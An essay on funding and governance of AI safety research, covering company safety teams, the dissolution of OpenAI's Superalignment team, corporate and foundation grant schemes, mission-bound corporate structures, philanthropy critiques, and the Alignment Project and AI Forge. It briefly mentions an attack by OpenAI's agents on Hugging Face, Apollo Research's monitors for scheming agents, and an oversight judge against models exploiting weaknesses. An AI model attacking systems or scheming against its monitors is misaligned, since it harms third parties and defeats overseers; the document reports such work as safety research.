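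### From a finding to a product

If an outside group invents a training method that makes models more honest, it has to persuade a developer to try the method on a model the group has never seen, probably while the developer's engineers are busy with the next release. A team inside the company can test the method on that model and work with the engineers directly.

Anthropic's founders argued for building a company because safety research helps only if somebody puts it into real systems. More recently, Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its safety goals require departments to work together. For example, an outsider may find a weakness in the company's defences against theft but cannot reorganise the company to remove it.

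The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in Hubinger's experiment. Anthropic counts it as safety research, although some people in the field dispute this because it also made models more valuable commercially. Developers adopted it widely, but this was an easy case because the safer model was also the better product. A finding that a model is not ready for release costs the company money, and direct access to management is then of little use if management would rather not listen. All of this is hard to quantify because outsiders cannot see which findings a company ignored.

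Outside work also reaches developers, as Stanford's Cybench test did. Sampura Research, a nonprofit started by former Google researchers, is making a newer attempt. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Sampura plans to build a "judge" that combines human and AI oversight to help companies stop their models from exploiting weaknesses. It will compare this judge with AI-only systems and human reviewers on a leaderboard. A good result should give developers a reason to adopt the judge, though it is still unknown whether they will.

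### Salaries and scarce researchers

AI companies have a smaller advantage in pay for newcomers than for established researchers. Anthropic runs a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, gives the stipend as £2,310 a week for fellows in Britain, or about £120,000 over a full year. That is roughly $160,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used in February, and Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences is offering its own AI fellows $160,000 for 2027. A foundation can evidently match a company's cash pay at this level, but it can't match the company's shares.

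Anthropic says that over 80% of the first cohort of its fellows produced papers and more than 40% then joined the company full-time. This is good evidence that the programme finds capable people. It also means that a programme for supporting outside researchers turned a large share of them into employees, when nonprofits and governments might otherwise have hired them.

High pay does not keep every researcher. NDTV Profit reports that some have left the large developers in protest. One of them, Alex Turner, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after objecting to its defence agreements. More than 1,100 researchers at leading developers have signed a petition asking the American government to help slow AI development. Most of them have presumably kept their jobs, so a company can evidently retain researchers who think it is moving too fast. The talent argument holds only if keeping such people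 makes the company safer, which depends on how much influence they have there.

### Computing power

The companies' lead over foundations is largest in computing power. One per cent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $188 million, more than Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. NVIDIA's gift is worth $50 million a year and has to be shared among researchers across Britain.

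The difference in computing resources between company and outside researchers hardly matters for small experiments. Granted AI puts the computing budget of an Anthropic fellow at roughly $60,000, and Thinking Machines Lab offers outsiders credits worth up to $50,000. The difference matters more when a project has to train a large model, or retrain one many times under slightly different conditions.

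But a company's safety team has to compete for processors that the company could use to serve customers or train its next model. An outside researcher with a grant for computing time at least knows how much is available. A safety team has to keep persuading its managers to provide computing time, and one well-known team at OpenAI failed to persuade them.

### The closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team

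OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. On paper, the team had everything that the case for company research requires. Leike joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do this work, he wrote in a thread quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

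Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20% of computing power. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for processors, even though its total use never came near the promised amount. One person quoted by Quartz said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

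Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's closure doesn't prove Lawfare's suggestion that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, because the team had just lost both its leaders and OpenAI planned to fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). The refused requests for compute are better evidence because they came before the resignations, although the accounts of them rest mainly on unnamed sources and on Leike, who had fallen out with the company. If those accounts are right, the team was short of compute, even though access to compute was supposed to be the reason for doing its research at OpenAI.

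By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. It disbanded this team too, in early 2026, and moved the seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had a different job from Superalignment, so its closure is weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI does now. OpenAI says it invests heavily in such research and builds it closely into the development of its models.

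Groups that depend on foundations can lose their income as suddenly as company teams can. This happened to the grantees of the FTX Future Fund in 2022. A nonprofit that loses a funder still has its staff and code, and it can ask other funders for money. When a company closes a team, the researchers can leave, but the company keeps the models and the unpublished work.

### What companies give to outsiders

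Companies also pay for outside research. This could answer several of the objections to in-house teams, if the funding is large enough and the company doesn't control the results.

The AI Safety Fund, the industry's main joint attempt to fund safety research, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own association, has managed the fund since. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still administered it. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients,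 who shared more than $5 million. One was Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model.

Manifund has found no new recipients in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The fund's original $10 million would cover about three and a half hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at this year's rate.

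Other companies have started schemes of their own:

- **Mercor**, which supplies AI developers with human experts, committed $5 million in September 2026. The money can cover researchers' hours, fees for using AI models, and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and awards go to their institutions. Start-ups that sell AI training data cannot apply, which rules out some of Mercor's competitors.
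- **Thinking Machines Lab** gives its credits for research on models with published weights. Researchers bring their proposals to the company, which has suggested subjects but will consider others. Since anyone can download these models, other groups can check the results without the company's permission.
- **OpenAI** is paying outside researchers through a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) sets the priority areas, which include safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents. It prefers work based on experiments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.
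- **Google DeepMind** joined Schmidt Sciences and three other funders in a call for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents. Together they offered up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* bars recipients from using the projects for lobbying or political activity.

NVIDIA's commitment to Britain is much larger than any of these, but less settled. NVIDIA says that most of the computing time will go to the wider research community and some to three groups, led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. It has not named anyone to choose the other projects, and it still has to agree the commercial terms and the choice of cloud providers. The providers will be NVIDIA's partners in Britain, and some of the research will use NVIDIA's security software. The gift is still useful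 to researchers, who badly need the computing time, but it is also a way of bringing them onto NVIDIA's products.

Control over publication matters because a company that pays for research on its own industry has a stake in the results. OpenAI made the clearest promise in November 2026, when it committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Neither the Forum's description of its fund nor NVIDIA's announcement contains a similar promise, and Manifund mentions none from Mercor. Their recipients may well be free to publish, but an applicant would be wise to get that in writing.

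The sums are also modest. The AI Safety Fund, Mercor's scheme, the joint call with Google DeepMind and OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project add up to about $33 million over three years, even counting all of the foundations' contributions as company money. Coefficient committed more than ten times as much in 2025 alone.

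## The case for companies that combine investors' returns with a mission

If safety researchers need to work on the best models, somebody has to pay for those models, and donors can't. The thirteen funders in Manifund's digest together expect to give less in all of 2026 than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a month. Investors have enough money but want a return on it. Supporters of mission-bound companies want to take investors' money and write the mission into the company's ownership and control, so that shareholders can profit but cannot insist that profit comes first.

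OpenAI made this argument in 2019, when it created a company under its nonprofit to raise billions of dollars for computing and staff. Anthropic's founders wanted a developer that could study the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and in 2021 they set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed the "windfall clause" for a different purpose, to share the gains with the public if AI made one company extraordinarily rich.

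Some funders of AI safety now invest in much smaller companies. According to Manifund, Macroscopic does so in its areas of interest, and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, makes venture investments of "up to $5M, and sometimes much more". The argument about capital is weaker for these companies, because a foundation could give a start-up $5 million.

### What an ordinary company owes its shareholders

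Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. But courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made honestly and with enough information, and a board could defend a large safety budget as good for long-run profits.

A company's board can run into legal trouble when it openly puts something else ahead of profit. The two controlling owners of the classified-advertising site craigslist adopted a measure to keep eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever gaining control, and said they were protecting the site's culture of public service. In 2010 a Delaware court struck the measure down because the directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that deliberately did not maximise its value for shareholders. An AI developer that abandoned a profitable model purely to protect the public might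 face the same objection.

Investors also have power because they can refuse to invest if the mission looks too expensive. A company that needs billions of dollars of new money every year has to offer terms they will accept, whatever legal duties its directors have.

### Who controls the company and who receives the surplus

The table compares the legal forms by who chooses the directors, who receives the surplus, who can enforce the mission and who can change the rules. It shows the usual arrangements under American law, though a company can combine forms and negotiate different terms.

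| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who receives the surplus | Who can enforce the mission | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of a company | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders, including the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board; the state attorney general can act against the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, within charity law |
| Capped return | Whoever holds the votes, since a cap does not affect them | Investors up to the cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit, under its agreement with investors | The parties to the agreement |
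| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| Trust that elects directors | Trustees, for some or all seats | Shareholders | Trustees, by choosing different directors | Whoever the company's charter allows, often including shareholders |
| Foundation's investment for a charitable purpose | Shareholders, sometimes with a seat for the foundation | Shareholders, including the foundation | The foundation, under its contract | The foundation and the company |
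| Windfall clause | Shareholders | Shareholders, but the public gets a share of extreme profits | Whoever has a right to the money under the contract | The parties to the contract |

Under **nonprofit control**, a nonprofit holds most of a company's votes, so other investors can own most of the shares without being able to dismiss the directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk's shares but holds about three-quarters of the votes. In the United States, a nonprofit has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and it should receive fair value if it gives up control. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can take it to court. Members of the public usually can't, and an attorney general has thousands of other charities to oversee.

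A nonprofit that owns part of the company also has a financial reason to want it to grow. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can honestly believe that a higher share price will let them do more good. If they do, they are poorly placed to judge whether the company should give up revenue for safety.

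The public benefit corporation, which Delaware introduced in 2013, changes directors' duties but leaves control with shareholders. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. A decision is generally safe from challenge if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in it, and a sensible person could have approved it.

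The people who might benefit from the mission have no right to sue over it. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Anthropic's valuation at its stock-market debut at $1.5 trillion. For a company of that size, 2% would be $30 billion, while $2 million is about one part in 750,000. Many more people can therefore bring a case after a listing, but they still have to persuade a court that the directors' balance between returns and mission was indefensible. Shareholders who think the company spends too much on its mission can also sue.

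The board and a majority of shareholders can also drop the public benefit. Until 2020, this required two-thirds of the votes. Delaware requires the company to report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years, but the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

**A trust that elects directors** gives that choice to people who earn nothing from the company's growth. This avoids the conflict of interest of a nonprofit whose own wealth depends on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example in AI. Trustees still need to know enough to tell when directors are neglecting the mission, and much of what they know comes from the company itself. They must also be willing to use their power, because a trust that always appoints management's preferred candidates has little effect.

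### Comparing a capped return with a fixed share

A capped return limits each investor to a multiple of the money they put in, and a nonprofit receives everything above that. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company with a cap of ten times. They can receive at most $100 billion. Let *V* be the total value available to the investors and the nonprofit, in billions of dollars. Once *V* exceeds 100, the nonprofit receives:

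*V* − 100

Below that level it receives nothing. Now suppose that the nonprofit has a fixed 26% share of the company and there is no cap. It receives:

0.26 × *V*

The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when *V* − 100 = 0.26*V*, so *V* is about $135 billion. The cap gives the nonprofit more than the fixed share only when *V* is above that.

| Total value | Nonprofit's receipts with the cap | Nonprofit's receipts with a fixed 26% |
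|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $390 billion |

This simplified illustration does not reproduce any company's terms. It leaves out employees' shares and later investors with their own caps, and it assumes the company pays out all its value at once. A real company can have a high share price for years without paying anything out. During that time, a nonprofit that owns shares might be able to sell some, while one that gets paid only after investors reach their cap has to wait.

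The result also depends heavily on the multiple, which can set anything from a strict limit to one that investors are unlikely ever to reach. With a cap of 100 times, the limit OpenAI set for its first investors, the same $10 billion could earn up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would then do better than with a fixed 26% only if the total value passed about $1.35 trillion.

Whether the cap is a good bargain for the nonprofit depends on how likely an enormous success is. Suppose again that the cap is ten times, and that the company will end up worth either $1 trillion or $50 billion. If *p* is the probability of the larger value, the nonprofit receives an average of 900*p* billion dollars with the cap and 260*p* + 13(1 − *p*) billion with the fixed share. The cap is better on average whenever *p* is more than about 2%. But if *p* is 2%, the nonprofit with the cap has a 98% chance of receiving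 nothing, so a charity that needs a reliable income might sensibly choose the fixed share even if the cap is better on average.

Supporters of caps also value their effect on investors' incentives. Once investors are sure of receiving the full $100 billion their cap allows, they gain nothing from further growth, so they have less reason to push for a dangerous release that might bring in another trillion. The cap gives them no reason for restraint until they are sure of that return.

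A cap on investors' returns can give the nonprofit an awkward incentive to take risks. If the company is worth $90 billion, the nonprofit loses no money when the value falls to $50 billion but gains $100 billion if it rises to $200 billion. A nonprofit that cared mainly about income might welcome risks that investors would rather avoid. With a fixed share, it would bear part of the loss. A cap therefore suits a nonprofit whose board puts safety ahead of money, as the legal form is supposed to ensure.

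Caps on returns are also hard to keep. New investors can offer more money in exchange for a higher cap or none, and a company short of computing power has good reason to agree.

### Windfall clauses and company-owned funds

A company that adopts a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggested measuring profits as a share of world economic output, with the company giving away a larger proportion as that share rises.

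A hypothetical company might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the promise covers profit above $1.2 trillion. The company would owe nothing on a profit of $500 billion, but on a profit of $2 trillion it would owe $160 billion, which is 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold.

The clause's main attraction is that companies can sign it before anyone knows which of them, if any, will become that rich, so signing costs each of them little today. Asking for the money would be much harder once a company had it. But a company might also keep its reported profits down by spending on expansion, or move the profitable business into a part of the group that never signed. A company that rich might also be more powerful than whoever tried to collect.

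A windfall clause, which is a proposal for sharing the gains from AI, also brings in nothing until AI has made a company very rich. The most important safety research should be finished by then, so the clause does little to pay for it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that would receive money much sooner. If its stockholders approved, the company would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the valuation of its debut. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has also said the amount could grow with the company. In that respect the promise slightly resembles a windfall clause.

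The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its equity out of lobbying and political giving.

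The fund is far larger than any windfall that companies are likely to owe soon, but it does little to bind Anthropic, because the company controls both the fund and the choice of recipients. It is also not mainly a plan for safety research, since the company's main example was helping workers who lose out from AI. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, argued for giving shares directly to the public and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. That would take the choice of recipients away from the company, but households have no particular reason to spend the money on AI safety either.

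### Investments for a charitable purpose

A foundation can support a company with a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares. Under American tax law, a loan or share purchase can qualify as a programme-related investment if its main purpose is charitable and making a profit is not a significant purpose. The foundation cannot use the investment for lobbying or election campaigns. The investment counts towards the minimum that a private foundation must pay out each year. If the company repays a loan, the foundation must put that money to charitable use again.

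Anderson and Brown (2026), in *A grant isn't always the right tool*, argue that such investments let foundations do more because the money can come back and fund something else. Only a small fraction of foundations make them. One likely reason is that investing in a company is more complicated than making a grant to a charity. Even grants to companies cause trouble. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they closed it this year partly because of institutional friction over grants to for-profits, individuals and work close to policy.

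Whether an investment achieves anything depends on what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy raised this problem when discussing start-ups meant to benefit farm animals, a field in which it had itself invested. Venture capital firms and large food companies had put in more than $1.7 billion, and the most promising start-ups were turning investors away. Another investor who wanted to do good would probably only have raised the share price slightly.

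Investors with a charitable aim can accept worse terms than a commercial investor would, which lets them fund companies that commercial investors would turn down. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review about businesses in poor countries calls such finance "concessionary", meaning that the investor accepts a lower expected return for the sake of the impact. In AI safety, a foundation may add a lot by backing a company whose product would make AI safer but whose market is too small or too uncertain for venture capitalists, while it adds little by joining a funding round they are already competing to enter.

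The argument for mission-bound companies depends on commercial success to pay for safety, but a charitable investor is most useful where commercial success looks unlikely. A foundation that expects to do a lot of good and also earn a normal return should ask why nobody else has made the investment.

### Coefficient Giving's shares and the Against Malaria Foundation

Coefficient Giving plans to invest much more in companies, though grants will remain its main method. It expects its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Since October 2026 its default has been to pass the shares on to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a British charity that pays for bed nets.

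Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)'s *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit companies, and that investing lets Coefficient support this work on a large scale while returning some of the value to philanthropy. Coefficient will donate the shares immediately, and Good Ventures will not normally keep any. AMF receives cash only when it can sell shares or a company pays dividends, and it warns its other donors that this will take some time.

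Coefficient wants to avoid a conflict of interest. Suppose it owned 10% of a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and also funded a policy group that wanted the law to require such tests. Such a law could make Coefficient's shares much more valuable. Even if the group had good reasons for its proposal, opponents could say that its funder stood to profit. If AMF owns the shares, Coefficient gains nothing from the law, and AMF does not work on AI policy.

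In exchange, Coefficient gives up the usual advantage of a programme-related investment, which is that a foundation can use the money again for the same purpose. Here any profit goes to buying bed nets, so an investment costs the AI safety budget as much as a grant of the same size. Coefficient may also lose influence, because any votes transfer with the shares unless a contract provides otherwise. A funder that wants to protect a company's mission after giving up its shares would have to do so through the terms of the original investment.

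The separation is not quite complete, because AMF was already one of Coefficient's main grantees. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it was giving AMF $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If AMF later made $300 million from the shares, Good Ventures could cut its own gifts to AMF by that amount and spend the money on other causes, which would leave it about as well off as if it had kept the shares.

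Coefficient could reduce its grants to AMF because of income from the shares, but this is probably a small problem. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $2 billion over those two years to malaria work that GiveWell recommends. Most of that money will probably go out before the shares produce much cash. AMF also says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so the extra income need not replace existing grants. The safeguard would be stronger if Coefficient promised not to cut its grants for this reason.

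Coefficient also has conflicts of interest unrelated to these investments. Anthropic's executives favour it, and Smith expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth from AI companies. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with people whose shares would lose value under strict regulation. The Next Web similarly points out that the field's new money comes from the same few companies, whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it. If Coefficient refused such money, as Astralis does, it would lose many of the donors it hopes to attract.

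Coefficient's existing donors may also own AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. The AMF arrangement applies to what Coefficient receives from its own investments, not to Moskovitz's personal fortune. Even after a transfer of shares, Coefficient's staff will want to have been right about the companies they chose, which could affect how they judge a competitor's grant request.

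### Who can sue or dismiss

Critics who accept the legal forms of mission-bound companies can still object that a mission depends on enforcement by those able to sue or dismiss the directors. The people whom an unsafe model might harm can do neither. Those who have these powers usually have some reason not to use them. A nonprofit with a large stake loses money if the company slows down, and so do the shareholders of a public benefit corporation. Trustees have no such stake, but they may learn of a problem late, and dismissing the directors of a huge company on uncertain evidence is a drastic step. Those who can enforce the rules can often also agree to relax them.

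Supporters reasonably answer that the law can help directors without anyone going to court. The owners of craigslist lost partly because they ran an ordinary company. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they could have argued that protecting its stated purpose was part of their job. An AI developer's board that wants to delay a release is in a stronger position if shareholders knew about the company's mission when they bought their shares. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, made a related point about Anthropic's fund, telling Boston 25 News that an early announcement helps investors "know what they're buying".

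Supporters can also combine the forms so that one covers another's weakness. Trustees with no shares can choose directors whose legal duties include the mission, and a contract can require an outside body's consent to any change in the rules. Founders have the best chance of getting such terms early, when investors are keen to invest and the company does not yet need tens of billions of dollars.

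This answer is convincing for a company whose directors already want to keep its mission, because it gives them legal room to do so. It is much less convincing when the directors would rather drop the mission, or when the company will run out of money unless they do. Somebody outside management then has to be able to stop them and willing to accept a less valuable company.

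## The case for public money and wider control

Somebody outside a company's management needs to enforce its mission. Some critics ask why that should be a rich donor or an unelected trustee. They would rather have governments pay for AI safety research, or at least have a much wider range of people decide where private money goes. Some object to donors' power, while others think the research is too narrow or object to its politics, and fixing one of these problems may not fix another.

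### Donors whom nobody elected

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, makes the democratic objection in *Just Giving* (2018), a book about philanthropy in general. He argues that a large foundation exercises power because it turns private wealth into influence over public life. A company that ignores its customers loses sales, and a politician who ignores voters may lose office, but a foundation that chooses badly faces neither penalty. Taxpayers also share the cost, because an American who gives away $100 million can save up to about $35 million in federal income tax.

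Coefficient's staff decide which AI safety organisations should exist, and their choices can also influence public research. The UK AI Security Institute took up AI control after Coefficient had paid for early work on it, so one couple's money influenced what a government laboratory studies.

Funders can reply that Coefficient had no power to make the institute study AI control. Officials saw the early research and thought it worth continuing. That is roughly the role Reich defends for foundations, which is to pay for long, risky experiments that a government can later adopt or drop. Funders can add that an AI catastrophe would also harm people in other countries and people not yet born, whom one country's voters do not represent. And if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, governments would probably not replace the money.

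This is a good defence of a small private programme that runs alongside a large public one. In AI safety, private funding is large and public funding is small, so governments can take up only a few of the experiments that donors start, and donors decide what happens to the rest.

### One community's questions

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors make the intellectual objection in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own view of what counts as knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The study examines how the community forms in four areas: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

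These activities support one another. A student might come across the ideas on a forum, take careers advice from a group that shares them, win a prize, and join an institute whose papers the forum's members then discuss. If the same few donors pay for every stage, hardly anyone is paid to check whether the community's starting assumptions are wrong, even if everyone acts in good faith.

Funders can point to real disagreement among the people they support. MIRI wants developers to stop building more powerful systems, while Anthropic's founders started a company to build them. SFF runs separate tracks so that evaluators with different values can each direct money. A shared worry may also be correct. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a concern that only one community holds.

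MIRI and Anthropic disagree about what to do, but both start from the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. SFF's tracks all spend the same two donors' money. The objection to this overlap is therefore weak as a reason to distrust existing research, but stronger as a warning about questions nobody has thought to ask.

### Influence over regulation

The political objection to safety philanthropy is that it buys influence over the law. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against an AI company, Anthropic, which he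 accused of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups.

The objection holds even if everyone involved is honest. A legislator may hear the same advice from an academic, an advocacy group and a fellow working in their office, and take it for three independent opinions. If one foundation pays all three, the legislator ought to know.

Defenders reply that Congress has long hosted fellows paid by outside groups such as scientific societies, and that elected members still make the decisions. Anthropic could point out that the California safety law it supported in 2025 applies its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Opponents of strict rules also have money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million.

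Coefficient has a policy of giving away its shares, and Astralis refuses money from AI companies, but these measures address only financial motives. Neither stops a donor who sincerely wants a particular law from paying many people to argue for it.

Leicht is a friendlier critic. His essay *The Flood* discusses the money that AI companies' employees will be able to give away once the companies go public. He wants more of it to go into politics, but thinks it will provoke a backlash if it flows "too narrowly and visibly". His example is a draft federal law from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have applied a version of the strictest state rules on frontier AI nationwide, in exchange for overriding many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the exchange, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

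Leicht liked the draft, and admits that this influences his view. He worries that politicians who care about safety but would accept such a bargain will now keep quiet. One bill is weak evidence for that, especially as he thinks it would probably have failed anyway. But his proposal that donors fund more organisations with different politics is sensible, because a handful of groups now speak for the whole cause in Washington.

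### More foundations, with different priorities

One attempt to widen the range of donors is Humanity AI, a coalition that ten American philanthropies announced in October 2025. Its members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network, and it has pledged $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Members can give through a shared fund or their own grants.

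The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Little of the pledged money is likely to fund research on catastrophic risk. Critics who think the field focuses too much on such risks would call that an advantage.

The European AI & Society Fund does something similar. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the fund's 17 funding partners supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries that year. The work included court cases, practical guides for policymakers, and research on the market power of large technology companies. More than half of the groups work on social or environmental justice, because the fund wants the people most affected by AI to help decide its future.

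Both coalitions raise questions that the main AI safety funders seldom ask, so they are a fair answer to the intellectual objection. They don't answer Reich's objection, since voters have no more control over the Ford Foundation than over Good Ventures. The political objection also applies to them. The European fund has briefed other donors on how to help groups resist the European Union's loosening of its technology rules, which is also an attempt to influence regulation with private money. People who object to Coefficient's influence but welcome the European fund's are objecting to Coefficient's opinions, which is reasonable, rather than to private influence on regulation.

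### How the Alignment Project works

Public money answers the democratic objection more directly, because ministers and legislators control it. The best test so far is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000.

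The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff scored short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and picked 101 for the next stage. Each selected applicant then spent several weeks improving the plan and budget with a staff member called a research sponsor. A separate panel judged the finished proposals, and a selection board made the final choice. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour projects they had helped to write.

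The open call reached people whom a donor's staff might never have met. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won money to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They are asking, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never have. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The UK AI Security Institute also funded LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

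Governments provide only some of the money. The public contributors include the institute, two other British research funders, and Canadian and Australian bodies. The corporate contributors are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and several investors also contribute, and some of them were already donors to the field. According to Manifund, the coalition has not published how much each member gave, so taxpayers can't tell what share of the programme's money is public.

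The Alignment Project gives grants to universities and nonprofits, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that researchers keep their intellectual property but must give the project a free licence to use it. No applicant may spend the money on lobbying. This rule avoids the political objection, but it means that someone else has to fund advocacy.

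### AI Forge

The American programme, AI Forge, gives companies a larger role. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that private industry neglects many security problems because work on them has no immediate commercial use, which is the public-good argument for having the state pay.

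The programme began by bringing together AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research problems, which the programme will review every six months. The problems fall into three areas:

- **Interpretability** means making a system's decisions understandable to the people who operate it.
- **Control** means producing evidence that a model stays within set limits, and keeping humans in charge of more capable models later.
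- **Adversarial robustness** means building systems that still work properly when somebody attacks them.

University teams will do the research for AI Forge. A forum of university, industry and government representatives will choose, fund and manage the projects, and a nonprofit will administer the forum. DARPA's launch announcement gave no budget. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts individual projects at $750,000 to $3 million, which would make them larger than most Alignment Project grants. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says that forum members are expected to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences. The project sizes and sharing terms come from private firms that advise grant applicants, so they are less certain than DARPA's own account.

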